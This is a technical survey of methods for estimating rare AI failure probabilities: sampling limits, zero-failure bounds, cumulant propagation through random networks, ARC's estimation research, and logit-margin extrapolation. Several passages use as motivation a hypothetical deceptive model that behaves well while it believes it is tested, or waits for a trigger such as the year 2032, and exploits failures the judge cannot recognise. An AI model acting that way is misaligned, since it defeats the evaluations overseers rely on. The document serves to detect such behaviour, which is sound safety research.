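# Combining structural approximations with sampling to estimate rare AI failure probabilities

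## The rate to be estimated and why counting failures is not enough

Low probability estimation means estimating how often an AI system fails when the failures are too rare to count. The obvious method is to sample inputs, run the system on each one, and report the fraction of runs that fail. This works well when the system fails about once in a hundred runs. But if it fails once in a hundred million, an evaluator with a realistic budget will almost always report a rate of zero, just as they would for a system that never fails.

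Hybrid estimators try to get more information from the same limited number of runs by combining them with a structural approximation. In a run, the full system processes one input and a judge grades the output. A structural approximation is a stand-in for the system's behaviour that takes little compute. The evaluator builds it from the network's weights, its activations (the numbers it computes internally while processing an input) or a learned score. Physicists, drug-safety researchers and reliability engineers have long had to estimate the rates of events they seldom or never saw. Such work on language models is recent, and Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, describe it as still in its infancy.

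### Why so small a number matters

Counting failures in testing is not enough, partly because deployed models handle far more queries than evaluations do. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that a typical evaluation set holds hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. A failure too rare to appear in testing can therefore occur regularly in deployment. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, calculate that at a million queries a day, a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output per query means one harmful output a day on average. The chance of at least one on any given day is about 63%.

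Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, a talk on work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), put more weight on how failure rates change when inputs change. In Hilton's toy case, a model behaves well until it concludes that the year is 2032. A capable model might spot inconsistencies in forged newspaper articles from 2032, so testers can randomise the details they cannot guess, such as the president's name. This defines a broad distribution of forgeries, a tiny share of which would convince the model. Sampling might never produce a convincing forgery, but an estimate of the probability of one could still expose the hidden behaviour, and developers could then train the model to lower that estimate.

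The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* extends the argument to any model that acts benign only while it believes it is being tested. Such a model will sometimes misjudge its situation, so its rate of catastrophic outputs in testing should be higher than a benign model's, even if both rates are minute. A rough estimate would be enough if it could distinguish the two models. The paper acknowledges a gap, however. If the model is waiting for an input that the testers can neither think of nor synthesise, their distribution may give that input no weight, and then even a perfect estimate would miss the danger. When a questioner raised a similar point at Hilton's talk, Hilton answered, correctly, that adversarial training (searching for inputs that trigger failures and training on them) has the same weakness. Still, a tiny estimated rate then supports a claim about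 the stated distribution, and is evidence about deployment only to the extent that deployment resembles that distribution.

### What the number refers to

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, define the target as

p = Pr[C(M(x)) = 1], for x drawn from D.

Here M is the model, which turns an input x into an output, and D is the distribution of inputs. C is the failure test, which returns 1 if the output is a failure and 0 otherwise, and p is the failure probability. Wu and Hilton kept M, D and C simple. M was a transformer with one to four layers, D drew tokens independently (random hexadecimal characters, for instance), and C checked whether the model's top-ranked next token was one particular token. Angell and colleagues worked with safety-trained chat models, some with several billion parameters or more. For C, they used a language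 model to score each answer for harm and counted scores of 0.75 or above as failures.

The rate p depends on M, C and D. Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that a stricter judge, one that also flags borderline outputs, raises the measured rate even if the model is unchanged. When failures are rare, most of the outputs a judge flags can be false alarms. Suppose the true rate of harm is 10⁻⁵ and the judge wrongly flags one harmless output in 10,000. C then returns 1 at a rate of about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, and ten in eleven of those verdicts are false alarms. An estimator that recovers this rate exactly has solved the formal problem, but the evaluator has still learned little about the true rate of harm.

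Missed failures are harder to reason about. If the judge has a small chance of recognising each catastrophic output, the estimate is too low but still carries some information about the true rate. No estimator of p can correct for outputs that the judge has no chance of recognising. These worry the Alignment Research Center more, because a deceptive model that knew of them could act catastrophically and still look benign.

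### Chance in the prompt and chance in the answer

A language model usually samples its output, so the same prompt can produce a failure on one run and a harmless answer on another. Let r(x) be the probability that a fixed prompt x produces a failure, which Jones and colleagues call the elicitation probability. The overall failure probability p is then the average of r(x) over prompts from D. The formal definition does not need to change because, as Hilton remarked, one can treat the model as deterministic and count the random bits that drive its sampling as part of the input.

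Wu and Hilton turned output sampling off, so r(x) is always 0 or 1 and all the randomness comes from the choice of prompt. Angell et al. and Dorman et al. instead held the prompt fixed and estimated r(x). Angell et al. also showed that checking one answer per prompt can miss many prompts that sometimes produce failures. Llama-3.1-8B complied harmfully with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave only its most predictable answer to each. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests.

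The rate r(x) for one wording of a request also does not carry over to another. For one request to the model Phi-4, the estimated rate was 5 × 10⁻¹² with the original wording and 1.5 × 10⁻³ with the worst of 25 ordinary paraphrases.

All this affects how an evaluator should spend runs. Take a system with p = 10⁻⁵ and a budget of 100,000 runs, and split the budget into 1,000 prompts with 100 answers each. If every prompt fails at the same rate of 10⁻⁵, the split does no damage, and the chance of seeing at least one failure is 63%. If one prompt in 100,000 always fails and the others never do, p is unchanged, but the chance of seeing a failure drops to 1%, because the evaluator has tried only 1,000 prompts. For m prompts with k answers each, the variance of the observed failure rate is

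(1/m) × ( Var[r(x)] + E[r(x)(1 − r(x))]/k ),

where E denotes the average over prompts. Taking more answers per prompt shrinks only the term divided by k. With a fresh prompt for every run, k equals 1 and the bracket adds up to p(1 − p) however the failures are spread across prompts. The standard formulas for plain sampling assume exactly this.

### The error of plain sampling

Statisticians judge an estimator by the estimates it would give over many repetitions of the whole evaluation. Bias is the gap between the average estimate and the true value. Variance measures how much the estimates scatter around their average. Mean squared error is the average squared distance between the estimates and the true value, and it equals squared bias plus variance.

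Plain sampling has no bias. If K of n independent runs fail, the estimate K/n averages out to p, with variance p(1 − p)/n. The typical error is the square root of that, and dividing by p gives the relative error:

√(p(1 − p)/n) / p ≈ 1/√(np) for small p.

In n runs with failure probability p, the expected number of failures is np, and the estimate's relative precision depends almost entirely on this number. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 expected failures. At p = 10⁻⁵ that means ten million runs, and a failure ten times rarer requires ten times as many.

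Counting takes a very large number of runs even for tiny models. To get their reference values, Wu and Hilton ran 2³² random inputs, about 4.3 billion, for each model and input distribution. Their rarest target tokens, with probability 10⁻⁹, should appear about four times in that many runs, which gives a relative error near 50%. The estimators they tested were limited to 2¹⁶ runs, about 65,000, for rates from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵.

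Mean squared error makes every error look tiny at this scale. Reporting zero when the truth is 10⁻⁵ gives a squared error of only 10⁻¹⁰. Wu and Hilton therefore scored estimates by a ratio, using the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true value p and an estimate q is p/q − ln(p/q) − 1. A tenfold underestimate gives a loss of 6.7, a tenfold overestimate gives 1.4, and an estimate of exactly zero gives an infinite loss. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, proposed a family of losses that stay finite at zero and let the evaluator choose how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. In their experiments, the best-scoring estimator changed with that choice, and a method that tended to overestimate scored best when underestimates were penalized heavily. Which estimator is better therefore depends partly on how much harm a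 missed failure would do.

### What zero failures can show

An evaluator who sees no failures can still set an upper limit on the true failure rate p. The probability of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies from the bench*, written for small medical trials, sets this equal to the tolerated error α and solves for the upper limit, 1 − α^(1/n). For 95% confidence, α is 0.05, and since the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is close to 3/n. Medical statisticians call this the rule of three. At 90% confidence the 3 becomes 2.3, which is why *CORE-RL* (2026), on certifying AI control policies, needs only about 45 failure-free episodes to certify a failure rate below 5%.

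The same formula requires three million runs without a failure to show that the rate is below 10⁻⁶, and three billion to show that it is below 10⁻⁹. It gives only an upper bound on the rate. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* cautions that a drug can have a side effect that no trial patient had, and that the formula can assign an unobserved side effect a higher frequency than it really has.

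Kaur asks how far a clean result should shift the odds between a failure rate of p and a rate half as large. A clean result on n prompts multiplies the odds on the higher rate by [(1 − p)/(1 − p/2)]ⁿ. With 520 prompts, the size of the public benchmark AdvBench, this factor is about 0.07 at p = 1%, which is substantial evidence of safety. At p = 0.1% it is 0.77, and at 10⁻⁵ it is 0.997. Even with 100,000 prompts, a clean result at least halves the odds only for rates above roughly 1.4 × 10⁻⁵. Kaur concludes that below such a boundary the field should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. That seems right for passive benchmarks with independent trials, which is the case the calculation covers. A structural approximation is one candidate for the other evidence.

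Any such limit has a stated level, which is how often it should hold over repeated evaluations. Coverage is the fraction of repetitions in which an interval contains the true value, and an interval is calibrated if its coverage matches its stated level. Measuring coverage requires a case where the true value is known. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) builds one by treating 4,961 recorded sessions as the entire population and simulating 1,000 evaluations of 3,000 sessions each. At every step, one can then compute the exact probability of meeting a failure type not yet seen and check the stated bound against it.

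The textbook 95% confidence interval, which is the estimate plus or minus 1.96 estimated standard errors, can have poor coverage when failures are rare. If no run fails, the estimate and its estimated standard error are both zero, so the interval shrinks to the single point zero and cannot contain a positive p. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) relays a warning from emergency medicine about this kind of normal approximation and the advice to use exact binomial intervals instead.

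### Multiplying three small probabilities

The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* gives a simple example of how knowledge of structure can reduce the number of samples needed. Suppose an analyst examines C and finds that it returns 1 only if three conditions all hold, and also knows from the structure of M and D that the conditions are independent. Each condition holds on one input in a million, so the failure probability is 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸. Plain sampling would need about 10¹⁸ samples to estimate this, while estimating the three rates separately takes about three million. The example illustrates ARC's wider conjecture that estimates based on structure can do at least as well as sampling.

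Three million samples is only an order-of-magnitude figure, and a reliable estimate needs more. With a million samples per condition, each condition is expected to occur once, so each count has a 37% chance of being zero, and the estimated product is zero about three times in four. With 100 million samples per condition, each rate has a relative error of 10% and the product has one of about 17%. The total is then 300 million samples, which is still negligible compared with 10¹⁸.

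Multiplying the three rates assumes that the conditions are independent. Without that assumption, the joint probability could be anything from zero, if two of the conditions exclude each other, to 10⁻⁶, if all three hold on the same inputs. In the latter case, the product is too low by a factor of a trillion. Taking more samples to estimate the separate rates would reduce the variance of the product but not its bias.

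An analyst who checked all three conditions on each of three million inputs would probably detect complete overlap, since the conditions would coincide about three times on average. Partial dependence is harder to detect. Suppose that 1% of inputs that meet the first condition also meet the second, and that 1% of inputs that meet both also meet the third. The true rate is then 10⁻¹⁰, a hundred million times the product of the three separate probabilities, but three million inputs have only a 0.03% chance of including even one that meets all three conditions.

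Such dependence usually comes from shared inputs. The Alignment Research Center gives the example of a small circuit that outputs 1 if x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₂ and x₃ are both 1. With fair random bits, each condition holds with probability 1/4, and multiplying the two gives 1/16. The true probability is 1/8, because x₂ appears in both conditions. The center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* describes a network that computes a complicated yes-or-no function of its input twice and outputs 1 if the two results agree, which they always do. An approximation that no longer includes how the first result was computed treats the two results as separate coin flips and estimates the probability of agreement as 0.5.

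In these small cases, assuming independence makes the estimate too low. It can also make an estimate too high. Parulekar and Liu attribute overestimates of rare outputs to a method that recombines parts of a network's activations as though they were independent. An evaluator therefore cannot treat an independence assumption as cautious or reckless without checking the case at hand.

### A failure of one in 100,000 and an imperfect flag

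Suppose a system fails with probability p = 10⁻⁵ on each run, and an evaluator who does not know p can run it 100,000 times. The expected number of failures is one. The evaluator will see no failures 37% of the time, one 37% of the time, two 18% of the time, and three or more 8% of the time. Dividing the number of failures by the number of runs therefore gives an estimate of 0, 10⁻⁵, 2 × 10⁻⁵ and so on, with a relative standard error of 100%.

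When p = 10⁻⁵ and n = 10⁵, plain sampling has the same mean squared error as always estimating zero without running the system. The constant estimate has no variance and a squared bias of p², or 10⁻¹⁰, while plain sampling has no bias and a variance of p/n, also 10⁻¹⁰. Unlike the constant estimate, sampling gives a valid upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁵ when no failure appears. The textbook interval collapses to zero in 37% of repetitions, so its coverage cannot exceed 63%, whatever its nominal level.

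Now give the evaluator a cheap flag, perhaps a score computed from activations before the system has generated any output. It fires on one input in 10,000. Because it costs so little, the evaluator can apply it to an enormous number of inputs and learn this rate precisely; a billion inputs would fix it to within about 0.3%. The flag catches 90% of failures, which is its recall. Only 9% of the inputs it flags are failures, which is its precision. In ten million inputs one would expect the following:

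| | Failure | No failure | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,998,990 | 9,999,000 |
| Total | 100 | 9,999,900 | 10,000,000 |

The evaluator knows what proportion of inputs are flagged but has to run the model to learn what proportion fail. Using the flag's firing rate as the failure probability would give 10⁻⁴, which is ten times too high. The flag is still informative, since a flagged input is 90,000 times as likely to fail as an unflagged one. The ten unflagged failures are hard to find because they are scattered among almost ten million inputs that look harmless.

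How much harm the flag's mistakes do depends on how the evaluator uses it. If the evaluator runs flagged inputs more often than they naturally occur, still runs some unflagged ones, and reweights the results to correct for the imbalance, the estimate will be right on average however poor the flag is. A worse flag only makes the estimate vary more, and more runs reduce that variation.

The mistakes may also bias the estimate. If an evaluator runs only flagged inputs and multiplies the failure fraction by the flag's firing rate, the estimate will converge to 9 × 10⁻⁶, a tenth below the true rate, no matter how many inputs are run. That error is small, but with a flag that had 1% recall, the same procedure would give an estimate a hundred times too low, and the flagged runs would not reveal the error.

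Finally, they may make the stated uncertainty wrong. An interval based on the scatter among flagged runs narrows around 9 × 10⁻⁶ as the runs accumulate, until it excludes the true value. The interval can also be too narrow when the estimate is right on average. An evaluator who reweights correctly but makes only a few thousand unflagged runs will almost never see an unflagged failure, so the observed scatter will nearly always leave out the largest source of error. The interval will then be too narrow in the same repetitions where the estimate is too low.

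## Estimating a failure probability from a network's weights

A flag computed from activations still has to process an input before it can judge it. The purest structural approximation processes no inputs at all. It starts from a description of the input distribution, uses the weights to work out how each layer changes that description, and ends with a description of the output, from which the failure probability follows. This method is cumulant propagation, which ARC introduced in 2022. The most thorough test of it comes from Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. (Their first author, Wilson Wu, is not the Wu of Wu and Hilton.)

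A multilayer perceptron (MLP) is a simple network in which each hidden layer multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by a matrix of weights, then applies a fixed activation function to each result separately. The activation function is usually ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The width of a layer, n, is the number of neurons in it.

### One layer at a time

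Suppose the numbers entering a layer have means μ and covariance matrix Σ. After multiplication by the weight matrix W, the means are Wμ and the covariance matrix is WΣWᵀ. This step is exact for any distribution.

The ReLU step needs an approximation, because the mean after ReLU depends on the whole shape of the distribution. Covariance propagation assumes that the numbers are jointly Gaussian. That is reasonable in a wide layer, where each neuron adds up many small contributions. For a neuron with mean μ and standard deviation σ, let α = μ/σ, and let φ and Φ be the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard Gaussian. Then

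mean after ReLU = μΦ(α) + σφ(α),

mean square after ReLU = (μ² + σ²)Φ(α) + μσφ(α),

and the variance is the mean square minus the square of the mean. If two different neurons i and j had covariance Σᵢⱼ before ReLU, their covariance afterwards is roughly Σᵢⱼ Φ(αᵢ) Φ(αⱼ). Here Φ(α) is the probability that the neuron's input is positive, so neurons that are usually off pass on little of their covariance. The new means and covariances then enter the next layer. A cheaper version, mean propagation, replaces the covariance matrix with a single number, the average variance across the layer.

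For example, suppose a neuron has weights of 0.6 and 0.8 on two independent standard Gaussian inputs. Its weighted sum has mean 0 and variance 0.36 + 0.64 = 1, so α is 0. Since φ(0) is 0.399 and Φ(0) is 0.5, the mean after ReLU is 0.399, the mean square is 0.5 and the variance is 0.5 − 0.159 = 0.341. These values are exact apart from rounding, because a weighted sum of independent Gaussian inputs is Gaussian.

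A second neuron that reads only the first input, with weight 1, has covariance 0.6 with the first neuron before ReLU. After ReLU, the approximate formula gives a covariance of 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.15, while the true value is 0.18. The formula keeps only the first term of a series in powers of the covariance, and the next term would add 0.029. In a wide random network the covariance between two different neurons is typically of order 1/√n, so the higher powers matter much less.

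### Why the tail needs more than a mean and a variance

Means and covariances are the first two orders of cumulants, a family of summary statistics. Third-order cumulants measure skew, and higher orders measure subtler departures from a Gaussian, whose cumulants above the second order are all zero. A small skew barely changes a network's average output, but it can greatly change the probability of an extreme output.

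To see this, suppose an output neuron adds up 256 independent activations like the one above, with equal weights, and the system fails when the total exceeds its mean by t standard deviations. One activation has a skewness of 1.64, and the total has a skewness of 1.64/√256, or about 0.10. Writing γ for the skewness of the total, the first correction to the Gaussian tail gives

Pr[failure] ≈ 1 − Φ(t) + (γ/6)(t² − 1)φ(t).

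The table compares this with the Gaussian estimate and with a nearly exact calculation.

| Threshold t | Gaussian | With skewness | Nearly exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.3 × 10⁻³ | 2.0 × 10⁻³ | 2.0 × 10⁻³ |
| 4 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 6.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 5 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 9.0 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 6 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.6 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁸ |

At three standard deviations, the skewness correction removes nearly all the error. At six, the Gaussian estimate is too low by a factor of 17, and the corrected one is still too low by a factor of more than three. An estimate that uses any fixed number of cumulants fails if the threshold is far enough out. The calculation involves no randomness, so its variance is zero, all of its error is bias, and repeating it would not reveal the problem.

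The correction is one case of a general method for taking cumulants through an activation function. The method rewrites the function as a sum of Hermite polynomials, which begin 1, z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. For a standard Gaussian z,

ReLU(z) ≈ 0.399 + 0.5z + 0.199(z² − 1),

and no other quadratic has a smaller mean squared error. The first coefficient is the mean of the worked neuron, and the second is the Φ(0) that multiplied its covariance. Polynomials are convenient because the cumulants of a polynomial in z follow exactly from the cumulants of z. For a threshold function, which is 1 above t and 0 below it, the coefficient of z³ − 3z is (t² − 1)φ(t)/6. The average of z³ − 3z for a standardised variable is its skewness, which gives the correction above.

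The full algorithm tracks all cumulants up to a chosen order K. The covariance between two different neurons shrinks as the network gets wider, but a neuron's variance (its covariance with itself) does not. Cutting the series short for cumulants in which the same neuron appears more than once therefore leaves an error that extra width cannot remove. Wu and colleagues compute these cumulants separately (for K = 2, using the exact variance formula above), and for odd K they also track one summary number from the next order up. When they removed both adjustments, the error stopped falling with width and the method was no longer competitive with sampling.

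### Beating plain sampling on random networks

Wu and colleagues studied untrained ReLU networks. They drew each weight independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 2/n, a standard initialisation for such networks, and used standard Gaussian inputs. The algorithm received the weights of one network and estimated that network's mean output. The researchers averaged the squared error over random draws of the weights.

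Plain sampling needs about 1/ε² runs to reach a typical error of ε. Each run takes about n² operations in a network of width n, so the total is about n²/ε². Tracking cumulants up to order K reduces the mean squared error to the order of 1/nᴷ. For K of 3 or more, the fastest version takes about nᴷ operations, because it stores the highest-order cumulants in factorised form instead of listing every entry (there are 16.8 million third-order entries at width 256). To reach an error of ε, an evaluator picks the smallest K for which 1/nᴷ is at most ε². Since K − 1 would not be enough, nᴷ⁻¹ is less than 1/ε². The method therefore takes less than n/ε² operations, which is lower than sampling by a factor of n.

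The proof assumes polynomial activation functions, a fixed number of layers, and an error tolerance of order 1/n or smaller. It also ignores constant factors, which can be large, so Wu and colleagues measured performance on ReLU networks up to 256 neurons wide. For reference values, they ran each network on 2³⁴ (about 17 billion) inputs.

The method's advantage over sampling shrank sharply with depth. With one hidden layer, the method is exact. At width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they fell behind sampling when K reached 4. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the method's mean squared error grows with the number of hidden layers L as (L/n)ᴷ, which roughly fits their measurements. The error of plain sampling does not grow with depth.

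These comparisons count arithmetic operations and leave out redundant work that the current code still does, on the assumption that a better implementation would avoid it. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* acknowledges that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, though they are still faster with two hidden layers. An evaluator therefore could not yet get the full theoretical saving.

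### The rare-event test

Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a threshold that returns 1 if its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so that the mean output would be a failure probability. The networks had width 256 and four hidden layers, three with ReLU and one with the threshold. The algorithm tracked cumulants up to third order and used about as much compute as 5,695 runs.

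With 5,695 runs, plain sampling does worse than always estimating zero when the failure probability is below 1/5,695, or about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴. Cumulant propagation still had a relative error under 30% at probabilities 100 times lower, around 1.8 × 10⁻⁶. At that level, plain sampling with 5,695 runs would have a relative error of about 1,000% and would need more than six million runs to reach 30%.

Wu and colleagues also compared the method with two ways of extrapolating from sampled activations. The first estimated the mean and variance of the threshold's input from runs and assumed the input was Gaussian. Its errors were similar to those of propagating only the mean and variance, which suggests that most of the error came from ignoring skew and higher cumulants. The second also estimated the third cumulant from runs. It did better than the first, but not as well as calculating the third cumulant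 from the weights. Cumulant propagation was more accurate than every alternative down to probabilities of roughly 2 × 10⁻⁸, nearly 10,000 times smaller than 1/N. At still smaller probabilities, no method was much better than estimating zero.

The 30% figure is the typical error across a group of random networks. Wu and colleagues used 205 random seeds and sorted the networks by true probability, which an evaluator would not know. An evaluator with one network gets a single estimate, with no spread of estimates from which to calculate a confidence interval. If that network is unusual, the estimate is biased by an unknown amount.

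Bias may also have affected an experiment in which Wu and colleagues used the propagated estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate one of width 16. This was slightly less efficient than training with ordinary sampling. They suggest this may be because sampling errors are independent from one update to the next and tend to cancel, while a bias persists. Another possible reason they give is that the estimator's guarantees cover random networks, not partly trained ones.

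### What makes an estimator mechanistic

ARC calls estimators like this one "mechanistic", meaning that they deduce a network's behaviour from its structure. The term has no formal definition, but according to one ARC researcher, the organisation's usual informal rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to every component of a network as well as to the whole.

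The same researcher gives an example from number theory. Each whole number up to 2³⁰ scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and the task is to estimate the average score. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 40. A sampler would divide by 1,000 and estimate 0.04. A mechanistic estimator might start by assuming that the two scores are equally common and that knowing one number's score doesn't help predict another's. The unchecked scores then have an expected sum of zero, so the estimate is 40/2³⁰, or about 4 × 10⁻⁸. The estimator may choose at random which numbers to check, as long as it does not treat them as representative of the rest.

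This caution suits a model that may have learned to look harmless on the inputs its developers try. But if the presumption of independence is wrong, the estimate can be badly wrong too, and correcting it requires giving the estimator information about the structure it missed.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that mechanistic estimators can always do at least as well as sampling if they receive the right explanation of the network. Let f(x) be the quantity to be averaged, such as the verdict of a failure test. In a first version of this matching sampling principle, the Alignment Research Center proposes that every architecture has a mechanistic estimator, and every setting of the weights has an explanation about as long as the weights themselves or shorter, such that the estimator

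- takes no more time, up to a constant factor, than 1/ε² runs, and
- has a squared error of at most ε² Var[f(x)], which is what 1/ε² runs would achieve on average.

In this version, the explanation could contain the answer, and the estimator could copy it without analyzing the network. The center prevents this by giving the network a second input c, called the context. The explanation must be fixed in advance, and the estimator must then find the average of f(c, x) over x for a randomly chosen c. With a hundred bits of context, there are 2¹⁰⁰ possible averages to estimate, far too many for a short explanation to list. The estimator has to match sampling only on average over contexts, because some contexts could encode arbitrarily hard problems.

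The argument for the principle is that a large surprise must have a cause. Suppose a circuit takes 100 random bits and returns 0 or 1. A simple calculation predicts an average output of 0.5, but the true average is 0.49. Sampling would reveal the gap after about 10,000 runs. If the outputs over all 2¹⁰⁰ inputs behaved like independent coin flips, a gap this large would not arise by chance, so the circuit must have some structure that the simple calculation missed.

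Several parts of the circuit might reuse the same bits, in which case the explanation can include the resulting correlations. Or the output might depend only on the first ten bits, and the circuit happens to return 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then only needs to state that the other 90 bits are irrelevant, because the estimator can check the 1,024 combinations itself. If it has time to check only 512, it can assume that the circuit returns 1 on half of the rest and still do slightly better than sampling.

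This is a reason to expect that good explanations exist, but not that anyone can find them. The center therefore has another version of the principle, in which a second algorithm builds the explanation while the network is being trained, using about as much compute as the training does. That version would be far more useful, but it is a much stronger claim.

For rare failures, a proof of the principle would guarantee little by itself. It would show only that the estimator's mean squared error is no worse than that of plain sampling with N runs. Always answering zero has a smaller error than sampling once p falls below about 1/N, so an estimator could satisfy the bound while missing every rare failure. ARC hopes that a mechanistic estimator able to match sampling on every network would do much better than sampling on highly structured ones. The rare-event test shows that a large improvement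 is possible on random networks, but the principle does not guarantee it.

### Deep networks, narrow networks and inputs known only as data

Even for random MLPs, Wu and colleagues do not know whether a mechanistic method can match sampling as the number of layers grows without limit, or at a fixed width as the required error shrinks towards zero. Their algorithm performs poorly on narrow networks, especially deep ones. Tracking more cumulants can make the estimate worse on these networks, so an evaluator cannot assume that a higher K is safer.

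The input distribution is a further obstacle because the prompts people send to a language model are available only as examples, not as a formula like a Gaussian's. ARC would allow sampling here, on the grounds that training has optimised the model to look good, while nothing has optimised the outside world in that way. In a simple case where the inputs are Gaussian with a known variance and an unknown mean, one can estimate the mean from T examples and then calculate the average output for the fitted Gaussian. The squared error falls as 1/T, as with plain sampling, but with a smaller constant.

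ARC has spent little time on more realistic distributions. These look considerably harder for rare failures, because a fitted distribution can easily give too little weight to the inputs that cause the failures.

### Trained networks

The method relies on low-order cumulants capturing most of what matters. This holds for networks with random weights but may fail for trained networks, which are the ones that need safety evaluation. Training can make particular higher-order cumulants much more important, and an algorithm that stops at the third order would miss them. ARC suspects that the estimator will need "advice", or extra information about which cumulants to track, which would change with each training step. ARC compares handling random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and updating the advice to the inductive step, which it expects to be much harder.

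The advice may have to come from observing training. Most cryptographers believe it is possible to rewrite a program so that no efficient observer can learn anything from the code beyond what the program's inputs and outputs already reveal. If a network's weights were this obscure, no efficient analysis of the finished weights could reveal more than the network's inputs and outputs do.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) made its first serious attempt to handle trained weights on networks with one very wide hidden layer, in which only the second layer of weights is trained. ARC did not expect cumulant propagation to work even for these networks. Its alternative method approximates the network by a high-degree polynomial, receives the polynomial's coefficients as advice, and computes the cumulants of the output from an infinite sum. When the hidden layer is enormous compared with the input,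 the method has enough time to approximate the sum by brute force. For hidden layers that are large but not enormous, ARC reported substantial progress but no full solution.

ARC's *AlgZoo* shows how quickly the difficulty grows with size. It is a collection of tiny networks, with 8 to 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. The networks ARC has studied longest take a sequence of random numbers and output the position of the second largest.

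The smallest of these is a trained network with ten parameters that takes two inputs and is wrong about once in 13,000 times. ARC derived this rate from the weights. The difference between the network's two outputs is a linear function of the inputs within each of six wedges of the plane. In four wedges the network is always right. In the other two, the coefficients on the two inputs are equal in magnitude to within about one part in 2¹¹, so the network errs only in a thin sliver beside the line where the inputs are equal. The sliver covers about 1/(2π × 2¹¹) of the plane, or 1 in 13,000. The calculation took a handful of operations, whereas sampling would have needed tens of thousands of runs.

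The next network has 32 parameters, takes three numbers as input and is right 98.5% of the time. ARC roughly matched the efficiency of sampling on it by exploiting approximate symmetries in its weights. The third network has 432 parameters, takes ten numbers and is right 95.3% of the time. ARC has not matched sampling on this one, though it worked out approximately what five of the 16 hidden neurons do. One stores the largest number so far, excluding the most recent. Most of the other neurons have denser connections that ARC could not analyze this way, and the approximation errors built up. Sampling, by contrast, needs only about 2,000 runs to measure the network's 4.7% error rate to within a tenth of its value. ARC has posed matching sampling on this network as an open challenge, and says that success on most of the larger *AlgZoo* models would be a major breakthrough.

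ARC's more recent estimation results still concern random problems. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers random geometric regions, random logical formulas and random matrices, and ARC's public estimation contest also uses random MLPs. The ARC researcher concedes that, for the task of identifying structure and feeding it to an estimator, there is not yet "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand".

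In *Returning to ARC*, ARC's new executive director gives the example of a language model solving randomly generated maths problems. Nobody can predict the model's success rate by analysing how it works, though anyone can measure it by running the model. The director thinks good explanations of such behaviour very likely exist, but sees a less than 50% chance that finding them is tractable. The director also gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its work obsolete. Those goals include finding such explanations automatically for trained models.

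## Extrapolating from sampled activations and scores

Cumulant propagation needs weights that behave much like random ones and a formula for the inputs. An evaluator of a trained language model usually has neither, but can run the model and measure how close each run came to failing. An extrapolation method fits a probability distribution to these measurements and estimates the failure probability p from the part of the distribution beyond the data. It can use far fewer than 1/p runs because it assumes the distribution's shape where it has no observations.

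### A Gaussian fit to the failure margin

The failure margin is a number that is positive when the system fails and negative otherwise. If failure means that a language model ranks a target token first, the margin is the target's logit (the raw score the model gives a token) minus the highest logit of any other token. Suppose the margins in a sample of runs have a negative mean μ and standard deviation σ. Failure then starts t = −μ/σ standard deviations above the mean. If the margins are Gaussian, the failure probability is p = 1 − Φ(t).

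With t = 4, this gives p = 3.2 × 10⁻⁵. An evaluator who underestimates σ by 11% will place the threshold at 4/0.89, or about 4.5 standard deviations, and report 3.4 × 10⁻⁶, which is too low by a factor of more than nine. Each 1% error in σ changes the estimate by about 17% near t = 4 and by about 37% near t = 6, where p is about 10⁻⁹.

Sampling noise alone seldom causes an 11% error in σ. For Gaussian margins, the relative standard error of σ after n runs is about 1/√(2n), which is 11% for 41 runs and 0.7% for 10,000. With 10,000 runs and t = 4, the estimate of p has a relative error of about 13%, compared with nearly 180% for plain sampling.

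The margins may not be Gaussian. Suppose that 99% of inputs give margins with a standard deviation of 1, the other 1% give margins with a standard deviation of 2, and failure starts 4 units above the common mean. The true failure probability is 2.6 × 10⁻⁴. The 1% barely affects the fitted standard deviation, which is 1.015, and the Gaussian estimate is 4.1 × 10⁻⁵, more than six times too low. This error is bias, so more runs would not reduce it.

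Wu and Hilton tested a version of this fit, called Gaussian logit difference (GLD), as a baseline. They replaced the exact Gaussian tail with a similar formula that has four adjustable constants, and set the constants using the true probabilities. Even so, GLD did barely better than giving the same estimate for every token.

### Quadratic logit decomposition

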